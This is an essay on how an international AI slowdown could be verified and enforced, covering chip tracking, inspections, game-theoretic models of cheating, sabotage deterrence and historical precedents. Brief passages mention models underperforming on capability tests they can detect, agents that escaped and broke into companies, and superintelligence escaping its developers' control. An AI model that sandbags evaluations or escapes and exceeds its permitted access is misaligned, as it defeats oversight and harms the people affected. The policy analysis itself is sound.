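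Public information is not enough to trace every AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had located the data centres housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, which leaves hundreds of thousands to millions with no known owner. Governments could demand customer records and enter buildings, so they should be able to trace many more chips, but smuggled chips leave few records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

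Satellites would protect quite well against secret training at today's frontier scale, at least on a single site, but poorly against violations of MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, near the edge of what satellites can find, could pass that limit in about two days, but would need more than six years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP of a leading model.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced ones. Three firms produce the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record each chip and follow it to a monitored site. MIRI's draft would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

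China has its own emerging supply chain, so it would have to admit inspectors too. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. That could change if much simpler chips became good enough to train dangerous models, but a factory making them would still be easier to find than the small data centres it supplied.

### Telling training from ordinary use

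Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must check how they are being used. Developers normally train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. Answering customers' questions requires far less traffic between chips. Inspectors could therefore require cables too slow for practical large-scale training but fast enough to serve customers.

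Training a model is becoming harder to distinguish from running it for customers. When developers train a model by trial and error, they spend much of the compute running it on practice tasks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but a rival government is unlikely to trust these records.

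A more reliable method is to re-run some of the work. The data centre's operator declares every job, and inspectors repeat a random sample on a machine they trust to see whether the results match. If a company disguised 500 forbidden training jobs as ordinary work and inspectors re-ran 1 per cent of all jobs, they would have a better than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Identical jobs can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors need to know how much variation the chips alone can cause.

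They also need proof that the operator has declared everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment outside the chips that records evidence of all the data entering and leaving a cluster. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a wider system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. It predicts that checking only the total training compute, or only the split between training and customer use, would not be enough against a determined cheat.

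If no method gives enough assurance, MIRI's draft requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. This works with today's technology, but customers would lose the services those chips provide.

### Inspectors and informants

Under the draft, inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. They could also visit suspicious undeclared sites, and the host country would have to let them in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, so nobody could empty a large data centre unnoticed.

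But every such visit needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and treat a refusal as a warning sign. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests a stronger version in which an international judge issues search warrants that the inspected country cannot refuse.

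Informants are most useful for exposing activity that is hard to detect by satellite. A secret project needs engineers, suppliers and electricians, some of whom may fear its results. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent them from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher also suggests rewards modelled on those of the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. A few reports can expose a country that cheats, but a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance where informants risk prison.

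| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | Usable now | Miss smuggled chips |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Usable now | Miss sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Resident inspectors | Usable now | May expose military or commercial secrets |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Cannot show that nobody is cheating |
| Recording traffic and re-running jobs | Research and prototypes | Must withstand attack by a hostile state |
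| Secure controls inside chips | Perhaps two to five years of development | Existing chips lack them |
| AI review of research code | Similar tools check code for bugs | Researchers may disguise forbidden work |

### Why a fixed compute limit gets weaker

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how long 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, again in FP16 at half capacity.

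| Years of further progress | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 16 months | 24 days |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 hours |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 10 minutes |

Governments could lower the limit to compensate, but at the slower rate they would have to cut it from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They would then have to find single chips in offices and laboratories. The limit can therefore last more than a few years only if research into new methods slows too.

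### Can anyone verify a ban on research?

MIRI's draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. It allows research on applications such as drug discovery. Some of the restricted work would be illegal, and some could go ahead under supervision.

Scher identifies 28 ways governments might check this. For known AI companies, he favours AI systems that read research code and alert inspectors only when they find something suspicious. Other options include resident auditors, sworn statements from several employees, and software that monitors researchers' work computers. Inspectors could also check whether training on monitored chips used any new methods. That would prevent a secret project from developing an idea on a few hidden chips and then applying it in a large declared data centre.

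The early stages of research are the hardest to detect. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers had devised about half of the new methods in two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the amount that anyone could legally keep unmonitored. Methods that work in small models often fail in big ones, so some important ideas need larger experiments, which would be easier to detect.

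A ban could still work without catching everyone. Most researchers want a legal job and a salary, and investors would leave a criminalised field. Scher guesses that worldwide effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, even the 10 per cent case would turn a threefold yearly improvement in the efficiency of methods into one of about 12 per cent. A 16-fold improvement would then take about 25 years instead of two and a half. This is a rough illustration, since progress may not slow in proportion to effort and one major discovery could undo decades of restraint.

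Automated AI research is a bigger threat to such a ban. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem obviously capable of speeding up dangerous research. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was more efficient than human experts at choosing AI experiments. Interviewing a few thousand researchers is much less useful if AI running on a hidden computer can do part of their work.

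Controlling such a model once it exists is also far harder than preventing its training. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The parameters of leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. A treaty signed today would therefore have to control the use of some existing models as well as the training of new ones. Inspectors could check what users ask the models to do, or let chips run only approved models, but both methods fail on chips that nobody has found. This is the most serious weakness in MIRI's draft, and it gets worse with each stronger model that companies release.

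### Training on scattered chips

A violator could also link many small clusters over the internet. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each legal on its own, would have 1,600 chips. If they worked together as efficiently as chips in one building, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days. Slow connections would normally leave most of the chips idle, but newer methods reduce this idle time by letting each cluster train separately for a while before combining results. At a quarter of normal efficiency, the run would still take only two months.

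The draft forbids linking chips in this way and restricts research that would make it easier, so governments would need to detect it. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, although a skilled group might disguise them. Another option is to lower the draft's memory limit, which is 1,280 gigabytes for an unmonitored cluster. Common training methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, so that is enough to train a model with roughly 80 billion parameters. With less memory, each cluster would have to train a smaller model or exchange data much more often.

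Barnett would also consider lowering the limit on chips, but this would subject more universities and small companies to inspection. Scattered training is manageable for now, because assembling 1,600 chips through a hundred false owners is difficult and leaves witnesses. The problem would be much more serious if better methods reduced the number of chips needed to 50.

### Plan A: progress under a shared ceiling

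The AI Futures Project proposed a different agreement in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* describes the course it recommends, Plan A, in a year-by-year scenario. In that scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of letting companies build it in 2030.

In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 writes that the two countries first declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop all new training runs, then let companies resume under supervision. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the later steps in *Introducing Plan A*. Both countries move nearly all AI chips to data centres that the other can audit. From the early 2030s they allow stronger models up to a shared capability ceiling, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those systems under heavy guard to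 work on alignment before going further.

Alexander argues against waiting much longer because arms control agreements often collapse, hidden projects continue, and better technology eventually lets small groups train dangerous models. MIRI's halt faces all three problems and may have to last for decades.

The scenario assumes that the two governments can trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. If each were as fast as an H100 and they all worked together, they could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 11 weeks. Alexander reports the group's estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, largely because it would have so little of the world's computing power. The scenario therefore relies mainly on more chips for progress and limits improvements to algorithms, which, unlike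 chips, could leak to a hidden project.

Plan A needs more complicated checks than MIRI's halt. Inspectors enforcing a halt can treat any large training run as a violation, but under Plan A they must decide whether a permitted run will produce a model above the ceiling, and models that can detect tests may perform below their ability on them. Alexander expects the monitoring technology for data centres to be ready in one to two years. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core parts of this work as not started or not on track. He adds that both sides would still have to trust the initial chip declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment.

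Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A details how governments would monitor chip use but lacks procedures for making decisions. MIRI's draft does have a rule for disagreements, which is that nothing changes without consensus in the council. That favours safety when someone wants to relax a limit, but it could be disastrous when better algorithms make it urgent to tighten one. The head of the technical body could tighten limits immediately, but only for 30 days without the council's approval, and either country could veto the change.

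Plan A would also leave a large stock of chips ready for a race if the agreement collapsed. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* attributes this objection to Tom Davidson, who calls the chips "dry tinder". It suggests limiting compute more and algorithms less. MIRI's draft has a milder form of the problem. It leaves existing chips in use, but its council could cap the production of new ones.

### Adopting an agreement in stages

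No government has to accept all of this at once. Scher and colleagues describe a possible sequence that begins with the United States and China:

1. They issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
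3. They test inspection methods while negotiating limits and bring in other countries.
4. They sign the full treaty and bring its limits into force.
5. Researchers use the halt to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Governments allow superintelligence only once there are solutions to those problems.

The first two stages need very little new technology. They would also be useful for Plan A or a more modest form of pacing because, as Barnett points out, governments need much the same monitoring to slow AI as to stop it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that early research and policy changes could make later agreements cheaper and reduce the security concerns. Testing inspection methods at a few ordinary commercial data centres would be a sensible start, because neither country would have to open a military site.

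Moving gradually also gives a government time to buy and hide chips before the limits take effect. Chip tracking should therefore start early, even if the two countries are years from agreeing on how anyone may use the chips.

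## Would the United States and China keep to a slowdown?

Neither country would have much reason to keep to a slowdown that the other could secretly break. An agreement might hold for a year or two if both governments could detect cheating in time to respond. It would be easier to keep if both believed that racing was likely to end in catastrophe for everybody. So far they have agreed to talk, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and to keep humans involved in military decisions.

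### The China objection

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using to hack computers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

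A Chinese lead would matter a great deal if developers can control a superintelligence, because the winner might use it for surveillance or conquest. Which country built it matters little if it is likely to escape its developers' control. The objection that a slowdown could let China take the lead is therefore strongest for people who think alignment is nearly solved.

### How far ahead is the United States?

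The usual measure of the American lead is the calendar lag, the time since the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. If a Chinese model released in October scores the same as an American model released in April, the lag is six months. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months.

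Benchmark comparisons miss models that companies have not released, and they can overstate how good a company's models are if it trains them to do well on the tests. They also don't show whether a country has enough chips to keep making progress. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", but his department helped write the chip restrictions, so he has a reason to say they are working.

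### How long would China take to catch up?

MIRI estimates that a Chinese company might catch up within six months of a US-only pause, which is roughly what we would expect if Chinese companies kept progressing at their present speed. The AI Futures Project expects catching up to take about 12 months, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods and would have less left to learn from them as they got closer.

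Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this argument into a formula for a generic leader and follower:

follower's speed = own research + δ × remaining gap

where δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Suppose China is six steps behind and moves one step a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from American work. If the Americans stop, China will have half as much left to learn when it is three steps behind, so its speed falls to 0.6 steps a month. When it is 0.75 steps behind, its speed is only 0.3.

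If the follower was keeping pace before the halt and its own research continues at a constant speed, then

catch-up time = lead × ln(1 / (1 − s)) / s

where s is the share of the follower's progress that came from the leader.

| Share of Chinese progress that comes from American work | Time to catch up from six months behind |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 94% | 18 months |

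MIRI's figure and the AI Futures Project's are thus compatible with the same lead, but they imply that different shares of China's progress depend on American work. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated it from the AI Futures Project's 12 months, so the formula cannot confirm that figure. Chinese companies also develop important methods of their own, and American companies might keep releasing models they had already trained, which would give Chinese developers more to learn from. Twelve months therefore seems optimistic, though six is probably too short.

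American companies could also slow down without stopping. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research moves at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed, so a leader that went slightly faster than that would never fall behind. But its lead would shrink to almost nothing, and it would have no time to respond if the follower sped up.

Some domestic limits might increase the danger if China kept racing. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A 12-month American pause devoted to safety research lowers it to 29 per cent, but an American deployment lag raises it to 87 per cent. The lag slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

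These results assume that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent in a race, 97 per cent with the lag and 94 per cent with the pause, so the lag helps slightly. The results are weak evidence against deployment lags, but a good reason to ask how any national rule would work if China ignored it.

### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

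The incentives depend on what each government expects to gain by racing alone. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and sole control of the most powerful AI a value of 4. The two countries share control equally if both race or both pause. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. A country that races alone therefore gets

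0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

The third column of the table shows the payoffs with these numbers, American first and Chinese second. The last column shows the payoffs if a race by one country is as dangerous as a race by both, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| United States | China | Lone race has a 20% risk | Lone race has a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
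| Races | Pauses | 3.2, 0.6 | 2.2, 0.4 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.6, 3.2 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| Races | Races | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |

With a 20 per cent risk, the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it, because a government that was certain its rival would pause would have the most to gain from racing.

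With a 40 per cent risk, racing against a paused rival is worth only 2.2, so each country would rather pause if the other does. But pausing while the other races is still worse than racing too. This is a coordination problem that trust can solve, because with these payoffs a country should pause if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will.

The switch happens when the risk from one country racing alone passes 34 per cent. If the risk is above 70 per cent however many countries race, a country should pause even if its rival doesn't. These thresholds depend on how much governments value control. At a 20 per cent risk, a government would still prefer to pause alongside its rival if it valued sole control less than twice as much as survival.

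The median estimate of the danger among surveyed AI researchers is only 5 or 10 per cent, so a government that believed them and badly wanted control would see a prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think the danger is far greater, so an agreement looks more natural to them.

The United States and China would keep to a slowdown only if both governments believed in the danger. If American officials think their own companies would race safely, the United States will race, and China probably will too, even if Chinese officials consider the risk high. Trump has called the companies' concerns a hoax. Evidence of danger that officials in both countries accepted would therefore help an agreement more than friendlier relations between their leaders would.

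### How monitoring could make a pause hold

Gan's model adds monitoring to the prisoner's dilemma. Both countries agree to stop improving their models but continue safety research. If monitors catch a country cheating in time, the other country resumes development, and both end up in a race with a payoff of 1.0 each. If monitors catch the cheating too late, the country that cheated gets a payoff of 3.2.

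A country keeps its promise if 2.5 is at least as good as this gamble. With a 32 per cent chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

so 32 per cent is just enough to deter it. The monitoring this takes depends on the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point where it is too late to respond. In the model, this is how long the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. If the window halves, monitors must work twice as fast for the same chance of catching the cheat in time.

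Monitoring also has to be worth paying for. Each country gains 1.5 from an agreement, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0, and will not spend more than that on checking it. The condition for cooperation is therefore

η × ξ / w ≤ C − R

Here w is the response window in months, and η is the cost of monitoring intense enough to detect cheating once a month on average. C is the payoff if both countries pause, R is the payoff if both race, and T is the payoff from a successful breakout. The temptation to cheat, ξ, is ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]. In the example, ξ is 0.383 and η is 27, so cooperation needs a window of at least 6.9 months.

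The response window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months. The follower stays the same distance behind, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up in less time.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
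| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost overtakes the gain at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would want to pay for it.

Governments could make the agreement last longer. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If both countries promised equally good safety research and could verify it, cooperation would become more valuable and hold until month 25.5. A slow response would shorten the agreement, which would hold only until month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its research.

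Limiting new chips would slow the growth of computing power, which should also help cooperation last longer. When computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation again ends at month 10.9. MIRI's draft treaty allows such a limit, but Plan A depends on adding chips, so it would need cheaper or faster monitoring to compensate.

### How much to trust the model

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so the date of 18.9 months is not a forecast. The direction of the main result is much more reliable: if chips pile up while models stop improving, each side has less time to react to cheating.

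The model's weakest assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a cyberwar. The model also fixes the follower's response window at 12 months if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks as well, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

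The level of monitoring that deters a calculating government is also low enough that 68 per cent of breakouts succeed. Raising the chance of stopping one to 50 per cent would cost slightly more than the agreement is worth to either country, even at the start. A government that misjudged its chances, or valued control more than the model assumes, might cheat and succeed.

The threat to resume racing may not be believable either. The model's payoffs are based on milder risks than those in its simulation of AI development. Under the simulated risks, a second racer adds so much danger that the leader would rather let the cheater win than race against it. The leader's threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

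Finally, the model assumes that every report of cheating is true, and it counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the danger of showing a rival your data centres. Both simplifications make cooperation look easier than it is. But the model also covers only a single agreement, and two countries that expected to renew it repeatedly would have more reason to keep to it.

### What the two governments have agreed

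China's first response to the American companies' call for a slowdown was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The Chinese government said the call came from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, so Chinese officials had some reason to see his plan as an attempt to hold China back.

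Chinese suspicion began before the call. In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

President Xi Jinping nevertheless discussed AI with Trump on a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a new AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought these steps were important.

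The incident channel could be useful. If OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into a Chinese bank in July instead of two outside companies, Chinese officials might have suspected an American attack. American officials could have used the channel to explain that it was an accident, though the Chinese might not have believed them. But the channel does not oblige either country to slow down, or even to report an incident that only its own staff know about.

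AI talks between the two countries have lapsed before. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* therefore recommends regular meetings with a narrow agenda, drawing on the two countries' existing agreement to discuss military safety at sea.

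Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. That agreement covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it does not affect how quickly companies develop AI. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

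In public, then, Trump is the one refusing international rules, but that doesn't show that Xi would accept a slowdown. Xi has offered neither to limit Chinese training nor to admit inspectors, and calling for cooperation commits him to little when the other side will refuse. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommends narrower work, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises.

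### The dispute over chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The best AI chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, one tier below the company's best. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own chips.

Chinese companies could also rent better chips in other countries. On 15 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this, which took effect four days later, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The department's export-control bureau says the rule aligns the limits on remote access with those on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also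 requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two leaders have not resolved their disagreement over chips.

Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking safety cooperation with China. Gan's model gives some support to this combination, because a slower follower leaves more time to detect a breakout:

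| Change | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halves | 13.3 months |
| The follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months |
| The follower learns from the leader at half the rate | 14.9 months |

The largest gain comes from slowing the flow of knowledge, for example with better security at American companies, but the chip restrictions may still matter a lot. If the follower had as many chips as the leader and was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months without any help from the leader's work. No agreement would then be possible at the model's normal monitoring cost.

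But a weaker China may also have less to gain from an agreement. In the model, the agreement ends at month 10.8 if the leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race instead of 50 per cent, and at month 2.9 if it would win 60 per cent. The follower gains less from cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat. Export controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and inspectors will find it harder to count chips if fewer come from Nvidia and TSMC.

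The United States could let Chinese companies buy better chips in return for inspections, provided the chips were used only in monitored data centres. It could stop deliveries if inspectors were turned away. China would benefit from the agreement immediately, and the United States would know where the chips were. However, American officials would have to trust the monitoring, because China could seize the chips.

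### Deterrence by sabotage

A country could also threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state aggressively tried to dominate the world through AI, others would disrupt its efforts, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to respond this way.

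Sabotage is attractive because it needs no treaty, and neither Trump nor Xi seems ready to sign one. It can also stop a breakout without starting a second race. That would help when a country can't credibly threaten to resume development because a second racer would make a catastrophe much more likely.

A saboteur has to detect a breakout in time, as an inspector does, but without permission to enter data centres. Satellites cannot show whether the models running there are serving customers or being used to develop better models. Automated AI research may also speed up gradually, so there might be no obvious moment to attack.

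Even if spies were accurate, many of their accusations would be false. Suppose they identify 95 per cent of secret projects but accuse 5 per cent of innocent sites. If one site in 20 hides a secret project, half of their accusations are false. Inspecting an innocent site wastes a day, but bombing an innocent data centre may start a war between nuclear powers.

Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war but usually only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. An AI company could restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, then improve its security or spread its chips over more sites. It might also hurry to finish before the next attack.

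Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for an agreement. It is more plausible as a last resort within an agreement, as in MIRI's draft, because inspections would reduce false alarms and each government would know in advance what could provoke an attack. If the two countries reach no agreement, each may still consider sabotage when it thinks the other is about to win. The incident channel and the planned military memorandum would help then, because a government facing an unexplained failure in its data centres would have someone to call before it retaliated.

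## What do earlier restraints on technology show?

Scientists and governments have held back dangerous technologies several times, sometimes for decades. These restraints worked best where a cheap substitute existed or where outsiders could detect violations. Frontier AI has no close substitute, and violations in software are hard to detect, but governments have some control because chips have few suppliers.

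| Case | What stopped | Who agreed | How others checked | What they gave up | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Scientists worldwide | No formal checks | Some months of research | July 1974 to February 1975 |
| Gain-of-function pause | New US funding for making three kinds of virus more dangerous | The US government alone | Control of grants and contracts | Some research on pandemics | October 2014 to December 2017 |
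| Montreal Protocol | Production of chemicals that destroy ozone | 24 countries at first, now nearly all | National reports and air samples | Cheap coolants and spray propellants | Since 1987 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union, then many others | Each country's own instruments | Little, because tests continued underground | Since 1963 |
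| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making and storing germ weapons | Now 189 parties | No inspections | A weapon many officers thought unreliable | Since 1975, with a long Soviet breach |

### Two pauses in biology

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s scientists learned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing viruses. The 11 signers, who included leaders of the field, admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

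Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) says the moratorium was "universally observed". Berg is hardly a neutral judge, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. It also notes that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of this research, so a scientist who ignored NIH rules could lose funding.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the recombinant DNA research that had been paused. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* required laboratories to match their precautions to the estimated risk and kept a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes, off limits. Scientists also planned to use weakened bacteria. For some experiments, the 1976 NIH rules required strains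 so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Supporters of an AI pause hope for roughly the same sequence of a short halt, a new safety method and a restart under rules.

Compliance got worse once there was money to make. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. Berg later doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for disputes involving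 "economic self-interest".

The second pause covered gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, often to learn how a pandemic might start. After several accidents at government laboratories, the NIH announced in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) that it would stop new funding for some of this work. HHS, the US health department, applied the pause to experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Work under existing government contracts stopped, but HHS asked scientists with existing grants or no federal funding to stop voluntarily.

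BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish their review in 2015. The review lasted until December 2017, when officials began assessing such projects individually. In May 2025, Trump ordered another funding pause. Both pauses relied heavily on control of public funding, which gives governments little hold over frontier AI because private companies pay for most of it.

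### Why the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to study the problem but not to cut CFCs. Two years later, the first members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. They then tightened the treaty until it required an almost complete phase-out.

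A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. A global rule also kept foreign rivals from undercutting them with the old products. Countries in the treaty restricted CFC trade with those outside it, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the switch.

Scientists could also detect violations by sampling the air, without entering a factory, but air samples cannot reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down.

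*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that an AI treaty should reverse the order of the ozone agreements, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. Governments would limit training immediately, then spend up to five years working out when to relax the limits. If they could not agree by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. This would give safety researchers time, though companies could also use it to prepare to race.

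### Nuclear tests and arms control

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history the following month. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. An informal AI pause could end the same way, with one party breaking it and the others rushing to catch up.

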